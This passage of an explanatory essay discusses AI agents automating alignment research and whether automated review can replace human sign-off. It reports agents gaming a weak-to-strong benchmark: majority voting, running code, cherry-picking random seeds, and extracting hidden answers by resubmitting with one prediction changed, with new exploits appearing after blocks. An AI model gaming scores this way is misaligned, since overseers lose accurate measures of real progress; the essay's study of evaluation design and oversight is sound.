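Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. People gave each agent a broad direction, which worked better than letting all nine choose freely, but the agents proposed and tested their own ideas.

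In early trials, agents did worse under closer control, when they had to follow a fixed series of steps or when the project committed to specific ideas in advance. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and an agent free to change course would have dropped them after the first bad results. Each training run took less than two hours, so these results support the earlier conclusion that short experiments should not wait for approval.

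The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of using the weak model. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

In one exploit, an agent recovered hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction, resubmitting the whole set and seeing whether the score rose. This worked because each question had only two possible answers. Limiting submissions prevented such exploits only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

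None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. A reviewer who approved the plan would probably have missed them too. Wen and colleagues concluded that others should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Software can run that test, but someone has to require it and choose suitable data.

The best method also worked on new maths and programming datasets, while another worked only on maths. A third had scored 0.78 on small models, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only 0.5 points, small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect they adapted the method badly, but either way, its high score on small models had not shown that it was ready for a large run.

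### Whether automated review will replace sign-off

Those who expect automated review to make sign-off redundant can point to its speed and rate of improvement. The share of bugs that the best agent missed fell from about 52% to 28% in five months. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach about 8% in another ten months. Agents can also check every experiment, in a few minutes each, whereas human reviewers have to concentrate on the most expensive ones. People were also relatively weaker than agents at catching severe bugs, which are the most likely to ruin a run.

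The break-even formula favours the AI reviewer even when it raises many false alarms. Suppose it catches 78.3% of fatal flaws and wrongly flags 30% of sound plans, as in the study by Luo and colleagues, and adds almost no delay. If 10% of plans contain a fatal flaw and the other figures in the example stay the same, it saves about 3.3 days per plan, compared with 0.8 for the human reviewer. But Luo and colleagues tested four known types of flaw, with instructions written for each, and a real training plan could fail in ways the instructions don't cover.

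The opposing view is that human judgement of an experiment's design and purpose is still the scarce part of research. Wen and colleagues say the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. The weak results on private code also suggest agents struggle when they lack knowledge of the wider project. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than control whether code is merged, but they base this on a detection rate of about a third, which the best newer agents have exceeded.

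However, the person signing off may not supply the good judgement that is missing. The researchers who designed the weak-to-strong task did not foresee how agents would exploit it. They also question whether research taste matters as much as trying a wide range of ideas, since an elegant method can do worse than a simple one.

Software could check the code and settings while a person examined the scoring method, the source of the test data and the reason for the run. With much less to read, the person might finish in half a day instead of two days. If this shorter review still caught half of the remaining fatal flaws, it would save time when at least 2.5% of plans contained such a flaw, compared with 7.4% for the two-day review.
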